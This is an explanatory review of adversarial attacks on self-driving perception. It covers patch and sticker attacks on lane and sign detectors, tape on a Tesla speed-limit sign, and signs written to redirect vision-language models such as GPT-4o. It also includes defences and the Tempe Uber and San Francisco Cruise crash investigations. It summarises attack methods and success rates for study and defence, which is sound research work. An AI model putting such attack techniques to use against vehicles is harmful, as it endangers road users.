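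The researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The software's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch and 0.9 degrees to the right without it, and the effect persisted in 12 lighting conditions. They then drove a real Toyota Camry at about 28 mph while feeding false lane positions, recorded in the simulator, directly into its software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten runs without it. Its automatic emergency braking never activated.

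No car drove over a full-size patch, so the complete sequence from printed pattern to crash remains untested. The Camry runs show what happens after the network misdetects the lanes, and the paper road shows that a camera can pick up the pattern. The learned lane detector failed, and the steering controller followed its output. Comparing the detected lanes with a detailed map might have exposed the error, but driver assistance systems of the time generally had no such map.

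Sato and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering the camera image. The attack remained at least 99% effective at every setting that didn't harm normal driving. To see whether the attack would work on other systems, they could test only three versions of OpenPilot's lane network. Patches designed for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average. In 2019, Tencent researchers had already used white stickers to make a Tesla follow a false lane, but on a stretch of road without lane lines.

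### Patches that work on several detectors

Car makers rarely publish their networks, so a realistic attacker would probably have to design a patch on one model and hope that it worked on another. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against two detectors together, hoping that a weakness common to both would also exist in a third. Their program adjusts each detector's weight during the search so that the pattern doesn't specialise in one of them.

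The researchers designed the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on both and on a third detector, SSD. The images came from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table shows each detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects, naming them and placing boxes around them accurately.

| Detector | Used to design the patch? | Score with plain grey patches | Score with random noise | Score with the optimised patch |
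|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Yes | 58.9 | 60.1 | 23.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 47.0 | 52.5 | 29.3 |
| SSD | No | 56.9 | 56.2 | 32.1 |

SSD scored about 25 points lower with the optimised patch than with the grey one. This drop was larger than Faster R-CNN's, even though Faster R-CNN was used to help optimise the patch. The improvement over earlier work is smaller, since the best older patch in the comparison already lowered SSD's score to 37.5.

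These scores are good evidence that different detectors share weaknesses, but they don't measure the danger to a car. The program placed a patch in the middle of every object it attacked, and the photographs were not chosen to represent driving. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on trucks in a driving simulator and printed some for real scenes. They describe the printed patches as highly successful but show only example pictures and report no success rates.

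### Signs that mislead by their words

The vision-language models that some developers use for rare scenes can also read, so an attacker can try to mislead them with text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed such models signs with plain written instructions. Their program searches for wording and colours that produce the attacker's chosen answer across many images. It needs only the model's replies, not its internal numbers, though the researchers assume the attacker knows the instructions the model was given.

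The driving experiments used DriveLM, a research method in which a model receives six camera views and answers a series of questions before naming an action, such as braking or turning left. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 answered the questions. Both are general-purpose models with no special training for driving.

GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time on images that had not been used to design the signs, compared with 2.1% when there was no sign. InternVL did so 51.3% of the time, but it also chose that action 33.1% of the time without a sign, and both of its figures varied by about 15 points. Much of its apparent failure may therefore have been poor driving rather than an effect of the signs. The maximum success rate of 93% given in the study's conclusion comes from a different task, in which a drone tries to identify a police car.

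The wording had the most influence. In tests where the sign was meant to make the car proceed, the full method succeeded 84% of the time with GPT-4o. The rate was 66% with good wording in plain colours and 58% with a random phrase from the shortlist in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English could also work.

Burbano and colleagues then tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One of the model's explanations mentioned a possible collision, but gave the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe.

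In this failure, unlike the one with the stickered stop sign, the model read the words correctly. It misjudged how much authority to give them, which is closer to a planning error, and the way it made that judgment was also learned. The DriveLM tests counted the model's written answer as the outcome, with no separate check like Waymo's validation layer.

Self-driving systems cannot ignore all written instructions, because drivers must obey temporary signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe three signs that all read "turn right". One directs a car around a roadblock, one is irrelevant because it concerns parking, and one would send the car off a cliff. The researchers criticise CHAI for testing whether text can deceive a model but not how the model weighs a sign against its user's instructions.

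Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both helpful and misleading text. The models read well, but visible text often influenced fewer than 10% of their decisions. Models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading text than helpful warnings. A defence that uses separate models for perception and decision-making kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

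The main tests involved editing images and handling household objects, so their percentages don't measure how often a car would obey a misleading billboard or drive past a "Road Closed" sign. The results do suggest that one model can make both kinds of mistake, so a test with only malicious signs would miss the second kind and give a high score to a system that ignores every sign.

### What a worst-case search can show

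If a system is supposed to recognise every stop sign, one stickered sign that it reliably misses proves that it doesn't, however strange the stickers look. A successful attack can't be used to estimate how often the system would make such an error in traffic, because the researchers searched for an input that would cause the error rather than sampling signs from ordinary driving.

A detector can be vulnerable to an enormous number of stickers and still almost never be fooled by a random one. Suppose a sticker is a 10 by 10 grid of squares, each black or white. There are 2^100 possible stickers, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If a billion billion of them (10^18) fooled a detector, a randomly coloured sticker would fool it less than once in a trillion attempts. The random-noise patches in Zhu's experiment are consistent with this, as they were not clearly more harmful than a plain grey patch.

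Real graffiti and written signs aren't random. Streets are full of words, and a language model might treat an irrelevant one as an instruction even if nobody intended it. The gap between the worst case and everyday driving could therefore be much smaller for misleading text than for printed patterns. To measure this gap, researchers would have to run the models on many ordinary street scenes and count the mistakes.

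The frequency of deliberate attacks depends on how many people want to interfere with cars, how much effort it takes and whether they expect to be caught. Past driving logs are a poor basis for estimating it, because an attack that nobody has tried may become common once someone publishes it.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may only mean that the search for a pattern was too limited. The signs that Lu and colleagues tested in 2017 didn't fool standard detectors, but researchers soon found signs that did with a better search.

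### Why the errors exist

A network can label almost all its test images correctly even though nearly every image is close to one it would misread. Lu and colleagues describe the usual explanation in their second paper. The misread images occupy a tiny share of the space of possible images, so ordinary tests almost never include one, but they form something like thin tubes that pass close to most real images. This explains how a network can be both accurate and easy to attack, but not what produces the tubes.

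One possible explanation for why small changes can fool a classifier is the number of inputs. Eykholt's classifier received images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. If every weight had size w and every input changed by ε in the most harmful direction, the total would move by 3,072εw. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only √3,072 × εw, or about 55εw. A deliberate change would therefore have about 55 times the effect of a random one, even if there were no flaw in what the network had learned. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, though one of the attacks Lu and colleagues used treats the network as a weighted sum near a given image. The explanation fits faint changes spread across a whole image better than it fits a few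 bold stickers.

Another possible explanation is that networks rely on superficial cues. If a network recognises stop signs partly by a texture or a patch of contrast that happens to accompany them in the training images, an attacker can remove or imitate that cue. This would help explain why patches transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar images could pick up similar cues. But networks with similar designs might also share flaws for other reasons, so transfer alone doesn't prove this explanation.

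Lu and colleagues were puzzled that adversarial patterns could cause such consistent errors across distances and angles. They suggested that the network might have learned to treat different views of an object alike, so its mistakes would also carry over between views. But they preferred a simpler explanation, that Eykholt's cropping had removed most of the variation. Later attacks on detectors involved no such cropping, which makes that explanation much less convincing as a general account.

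If detectors misread stickered stop signs because they rely on superficial cues, they could also misread an unusual vehicle or a foreign road sign. If the errors come mainly from the number of inputs, a car might be easy to fool with a printed pattern and still cope well with scenes that are merely rare. Engineers could test this by training a detector to resist patches, then checking whether it also improved on natural rare scenes that were absent from its training data.

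## Tests with stickers, tape and cones on cars in use

Fooling the neural network in a production car does not necessarily change how the car drives, because other software decides what to do with the network's output. That software might correct a misread sign or act on the mistake.

### Road stickers and a piece of tape

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an early test on a real car by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The researchers broke into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. They could then feed altered camera images to the lane detection network and read its output directly.

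Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to stop a Tesla from detecting a lane line. This worked on a real road, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and covered lines, so they looked instead for marks that the network would detect as a line. Three tiny squares in the camera image were enough. When the researchers stuck a few small stickers across an intersection, the car followed the stickers into the oncoming lane.

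Both results may have the same cause, since a network that can complete a worn line from a few fragments might also detect a line from a few stickers. The failure began in the perception network, but the steering software also did not reject a lane that led into oncoming traffic.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company praised the lab's effort but said the report didn't qualify for a reward under its bug-reporting scheme. Tesla had already fixed the main security hole that let the researchers take over the steering, but it didn't mention any change to lane detection in its reply. Tesla's defence depends on a human supervising the car, so it wouldn't apply to a driverless one.

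The following year, the security company McAfee made a Tesla speed up with a single piece of tape (*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). The researchers began in the lab with a classifier connected to a webcam. It still worked well when stickers were in random places, but four stickers in particular positions made it misread a speed limit sign. They then put stickers on signs and tested them with two 2016 Teslas, which had EyeQ3 cameras from Mobileye, a supplier to many car makers. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

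McAfee kept reducing the number of stickers and eventually produced the same error with a strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. On these Teslas, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the detected speed limit. When the test driver did so, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and he braked well before it reached that speed.

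Nobody had to compute the final pattern. The tape looks more like ordinary dirt or damage than like an optimised patch, so the test is better evidence of how the camera might cope with a worn sign in normal use. But it covered only one alteration and one old type of camera.

In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a Mobileye spokesperson suggests that the altered sign would fool a person too. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't realise it had been altered, but this doesn't show whether they misread it, because someone who read it as 85 might not have noticed the tape either. A person would also have other clues, such as the kind of road, that 85 mph was unlikely.

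Neither company planned to fix the existing cars. Mobileye said its newer cameras already handled such signs, and McAfee found no error in a very limited test of a 2020 vehicle. Fortune (2020) reports that Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016 and that Tesla's latest cars at the time apparently didn't depend on reading signs.

### Three published attacks on four recent cars

Tencent and McAfee both tested Teslas, and McAfee's were several years old. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, trying published attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they list five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested.

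Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on models other than the ones used to design them. One was Eykholt's attack on detectors, and another came from *Seeing isn't Believing*. Jia, Lu and colleagues published the third in 2022 and reported that it worked on one unnamed car. None of these teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from the original researchers.

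The researchers designed each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN. These surrogate models stand in for the car's secret network while the attacker designs the pattern. The researchers then set up stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs bearing the patterns on the roof of a car park, and drove each car past at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away.

An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show a stop sign before the car reached it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly every time. One car could read both types of sign and the other three could read only one, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. The team ran each combination three times.

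| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations with stop signs | Successful combinations with speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations worked in every run and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved stop signs on the same car, and no attack stopped that car from recognizing speed limit signs. The attack with the best record on research models failed on every car, but the one with the worst record sometimes worked. Success on research models seems to be a poor guide to which cars an attack will work on.

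Wang and colleagues don't know why one car was so easy to fool. They suggest its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or may still be using an older network design.

The two averages also measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past it. A car that misses a sign in most frames may still display it, because some cars store a sign once they have detected it.

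### Why one clear view can be enough

To test for this memory, the researchers parked each car and held up a sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, so these cars appear to store the sign and its position until they have passed it.

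With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are m of these moments, and the attack works at moment j with probability f_j. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are:

Hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

Showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that has a 90% chance of working at each one succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An appearing attack that has only a 10% chance of working at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

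If a car can detect a sign from d metres away, travels at v metres per second and takes t seconds to store a sign, the number of moments is m = d/(vt). A car that can detect a sign from 30 metres and takes 0.27 seconds to store it has about ten moments at 25 mph and about 50 at 5 mph. At 5 mph, the same hiding attack would succeed only 0.5% of the time. The slow speed of the rooftop tests may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

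In practice, the results at successive moments aren't independent, because the light and viewing angle change little from one to the next. If the result were the same at every moment, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true rates probably lie between these figures and the formula's.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of the formula to new measurements on research models. They assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and gave the attacker full access to each network.

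| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per approach to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt's attack hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that stores detected signs in memory would almost certainly store this one before passing it. Memory strengthens Lu's argument that movement protects a car, because the car may need only one clear view of the sign.

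It has the opposite effect on fake signs. On models the attacker had not used to design the attacks, the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had an estimated success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the paper's hiding attack.

Memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, though. The one car without memory resisted all six patterns the researchers tried on it, and the only car that any pattern fooled had memory. The makers' networks may differ too much from the surrogates, or they may be harder to attack for some other reason.

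### How much the failed attacks prove

Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination. An attack with a true success rate of p fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³, which is above 5% for any p below about 63%. By the same 5% threshold, a combination that worked all three times could have a true success rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed the results, because the outcomes never varied and each run gave the car several chances to detect the sign, but three identical results are common even when the true rate is well above zero.

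The 84 failed runs are stronger evidence when taken together. If the runs were independent and the average success rate across those 28 combinations had been above about 3.5%, at least one run would very probably have succeeded. The average was therefore probably low, although one combination could still be dangerous.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by all five candidate brands, even though they tested only one model from each of four brands. They ran all the tests at one site, on sunny afternoons, so the results don't cover night or rain.

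The tests measured what appeared on a display in cars whose human drivers were responsible for stopping. They didn't measure whether a car would run a stop sign, and they included no driverless cars. A press release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, still said that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and cited Waymo's driverless rides to show why this mattered. It also implied that the team had made some cars detect signs that weren't there, but the only attacks the team had tried on the cars were ones that hide real signs. Its results for fake signs came from research models and the formula.

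MIT Technology Review had made a similar mistake earlier, in its article on McAfee. It wrote that Eykholt's stickers had tricked "a self-driving car", but that experiment had tested only a classifier on photographs and video.

### Fake signs on the dashboard

Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes how a team from Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a drone with a projector to display false speed limits to a Mobileye unit. A sign shown for a tenth of a second fooled the unit, though many people wouldn't notice one that brief. The unit ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted ones of the wrong colour or size. The attack worked best late in the afternoon or at night.

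These projections were still pictures of signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried images that most people would not take for signs. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and steered it towards images that a detector would label as a particular sign. The results looked more like graffiti or advertising, and some included pandas.

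The researchers printed the images as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each arrangement. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The attack succeeded in 97% of all runs. They moved each car away between runs to clear any sign still in its memory from the previous run.

This is very different from the 6.67% success rate of the hiding attacks, and the difference is in the direction expected if sign memory has an effect. But the two experiments used different patterns and signs, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to memory. Ningfei Wang and Alfred Chen worked on both, so the later experiment isn't fully independent confirmation.

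The researchers recorded only what the display showed, so the cars' response on the road remains unknown, as in the earlier tests. In their simulation, the posters caused an unnecessary emergency stop in all ten trials. Patterns from two older methods caused no stops, apparently because the simulated car detected them too late to react.

Ma and colleagues also compared how people and detectors recognise a stop sign. They generated images from descriptions that left out one feature of the sign and recorded how often each group still identified a stop sign.

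| Feature removed | People who saw a stop sign | Images in which the detector found one |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All of these | 16% | 54% |

Removing the text reduced people's recognition of stop signs the most and the detector's the least. The detector still found a stop sign in 54% of images with all four features removed. This supports the idea that detectors partly rely on cues that people would consider superficial. However, the researchers made only three images for each description and tested research models rather than the cars' own networks.

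### Traffic cones in San Francisco

Protesters in San Francisco found a much simpler way to disable driverless cars, by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to do this in July 2023. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise in the city. KQED quotes an organiser who enjoyed the contrast between billions of dollars of investment and a car "just being disabled by a common traffic cone".

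The method needed no surrogate model, printer or knowledge of the software. It worked repeatedly on public streets, and Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of incidents over a few months. Urban@UW says a car stayed still until somebody removed the cone, but KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* says the car had to wait for a technician to reset it.

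According to Mission Local, the cars stopped because they treated cones as signs of an emergency. If so, perception may have worked correctly, and the cars stopped because their planner followed a cautious policy. The accounts don't show whether engineers wrote that policy as a rule or the network learned it, so the incidents are weak evidence about generalisation from driving logs. Stopping is also a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the bonnet.

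A human driver might well have stopped too, then got out, removed the cone and driven on. Neither a driverless car nor its remote staff can remove a cone, so the difference here is partly in physical ability, not only in understanding.

The cone protests are well documented, but neither the reports on the sticker experiments nor the car makers' replies describe a malicious sticker attack on a public road. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Tencent's research, and McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time". The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a driver who saw a wrong speed limit on the dashboard would probably ignore it and might never learn that somebody had altered the sign. Still, people who want to stop a robotaxi have little reason to design an adversarial patch, because they can do it with a traffic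 cone.

### Memory, maps and other defences

Sign memory protects a car against hiding attacks but makes appearing attacks easier. One compromise is to require several detections before the car stores a sign. The table extends the earlier example of ten independent moments, with a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment and an appearing attack that works 10% of the time.

| Detections needed to store a sign | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
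|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

A stricter rule blocks more fake signs but also misses more real ones. Each row adds up to 100% because the camera detects the real sign and the fake one equally often, 10% of the time. A rule that only counts detections can't distinguish the two, so the car needs another source of information.

A stored map can make up for a hidden sign. If the map shows no sign at a junction, the car also has a reason to doubt a sign it detects there. Mobileye's spokesperson named maps built from many cars' data as one safeguard for future autonomous vehicles. But Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them they found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera.

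But a car that always relied on its map would miss temporary signs. A driverless car could send a conflict between map and camera to remote staff if it detected the conflict and had time to wait for an answer.

Extra sensors help more with obstacles than with signs. Lidar can detect that a patch on the road is flat, or that a picture of a pedestrian has no depth. But tape on a speed limit sign barely changes the sign's shape, and radar can't read the number.

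Plausibility checks compare a detection with other information the car has. Tencent's researchers suggested that a car should detect when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and not follow it. A similar check could flag a sudden rise in the speed limit from 35 to 85 mph, or a limit of 5 km/h on a motorway. Such checks work best against absurd results. A false "Children Crossing" sign would be plausible on almost any city street, and a rule against ever entering the opposite lane would cause trouble where roadworks divert traffic into it.

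Engineers can also try to remove patches from the camera image before it reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues tested three programs designed to do this against their generated images on a research model.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

The attack still succeeded 58% of the time against the third program, SAC. NutNet blocked the most attacks, but it also removed nearly all the real signs, so it would be useless in a car. The generated images are hard to filter out because they look like normal pictures and lack the noisy texture that makes many older patches easy to detect.

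Another program, ContraNet, checks whether the detector's label matches what the image appears to show. It caught the generated images without text but missed those with text. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to the words on a sign, which would be closer to how people recognise signs. Attackers would then have to include readable text, making the fakes easier for people to spot. However, Burbano's experiments with GPT-4o showed that attackers can exploit words too.

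## Investigations of single crashes

The tests on production cars mostly recorded what a dashboard displayed. After a serious crash, investigators can often get the car's own logs, which show to a fraction of a second what the software detected, what it predicted and when it braked. Investigators can use these logs to work out the chain of causes, but not how often the same thing would happen, because they are studying a crash rather than a sample of ordinary driving. They can also only estimate what a human driver would have done.

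### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

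The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, from about 350 feet away, and no sensor failed. The errors began when the software classified her and predicted her path. It assigned each type of object a typical goal, so it predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane. It then adjusted the prediction using the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was.

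| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
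| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept one label for her long enough to detect this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that plan to work.

If avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. Uber added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

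The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at v₀ = 19.3 metres per second. If braking builds up at a steady rate j, the speed after t seconds is v₀ − jt²/2. Uber limited j to 5 metres per second cubed, so immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber raised the limit to 20 after the crash, and with the same maximum braking force, that limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes. The limit on sudden braking therefore mattered more than the one-second delay.

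Several parts of the system failed, and not all of them were learned. The unstable labels came from perception, which almost certainly used trained networks, but the typical goals, the discarded history and the braking delay were design decisions. The system also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It might have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label. The NTSB attributes this partly to the missing crosswalk too, which suggests that the label may have depended on her location as well as her appearance.

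More logs would probably not have prevented this crash. The situation was already familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven that 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, and their operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, which Uber had trained them to handle. But the software had no way to use that experience, because more recordings of jaywalkers would not change its rule of discarding an object's history. They might have made the labels steadier, which would have helped indirectly.

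After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for jaywalking and brake immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation shows that Uber fixed this particular failure, but the engineers already knew about the crash, so it can't show how the new software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

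### The person who was meant to intervene

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. While the car was moving, she had looked down 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided this crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when the woman was in plain view on a lit road 243 feet ahead. An attentive driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped before reaching her. This estimate comes from braking tests and sight lines at the scene rather than from people who faced the same situation without warning.

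The Volvo's own, simpler automatic emergency braking system might also have done better. Uber switched it off during testing because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

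Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the cabin videos. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. A human supervisor is therefore likely to be least alert when the system has been doing well, which makes human supervision a poor way to catch rare events.

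Investigations of crashes involving Tesla's camera-based driver assistance are also complicated by the driver's duty to supervise the system. In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. This does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. If a supervised car hits something in fog, the camera image may have contained too little information to detect the object, or the network may have missed an object that was visible. The system may also have failed to detect the poor visibility and kept driving too fast, and the driver may have had time to brake but failed to do so.

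Training on more logs could help a network detect visible objects that it had missed, and could teach it to slow down in fog. But more logs can't restore detail that never reached the camera, so the car would also need another type of sensor or a rule that stops it from driving on. Investigators would need a timeline like the one the NTSB had for Tempe to tell whether the network missed a visible object or the camera never received the detail.

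### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report and a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines scattered through the two documents. Negative times in the table refer to moments before the car hit the woman.

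| Seconds | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crossing against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane and walks into the Nissan's |
| −4.8 | not given | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan overlap |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | not given | The software stops tracking her steadily |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
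| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | rising to 7.7 | The car pulls away, dragging her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car accelerated while the woman was in its lane because a learned prediction module correctly forecast that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. Koopman still criticises the decision to accelerate, because it left less time to react to surprises and because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

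The system had forecast paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It seems to have checked only for collisions involving its own car. When the Nissan hit her, in full view of the cameras, the software stopped tracking her consistently within a second. A human who saw the collision from a few feet away would be very unlikely to forget that she was there.

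Just before impact, the software no longer recognised a pedestrian, but a cruder part of the system detected that something was in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. This part did not need to label the object correctly. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the car's software treated an object without a label as stationary.

According to Exponent, the car could have avoided the woman completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, about half a second before it sent the brake command. Few humans could react that fast. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit her might have slowed earlier, and Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, and Cruise describes the first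 impact as unavoidable. It remains unclear whether a typical driver would have avoided it.

### Why the car drove on

The dragging is easier to judge. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one subsystem detected collisions and selected the car's response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic, and in others to stay still. The subsystem misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. An error in the stored map contributed, because it kept the system from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane.

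The subsystem made the wrong diagnosis partly because it relied on tracking from just before the impact, when the car's own body largely hid the woman from its lidar. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them. The car finally stopped because it detected a wheel slipping, without recognizing that someone was underneath. It might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it had not detected the slip.

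After stopping, the car waited only a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. It was already doing so when remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This comparison is much firmer than the one for the first impact because it depends on a driver's ordinary caution instead of fast reactions.

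A rule telling the car to stay still after hitting a person or an unidentified object, until remote staff had checked, would have prevented the dragging even with imperfect perception and prediction. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. It would leave more robotaxis blocking traffic, a problem that had already brought Cruise heavy criticism, and he suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

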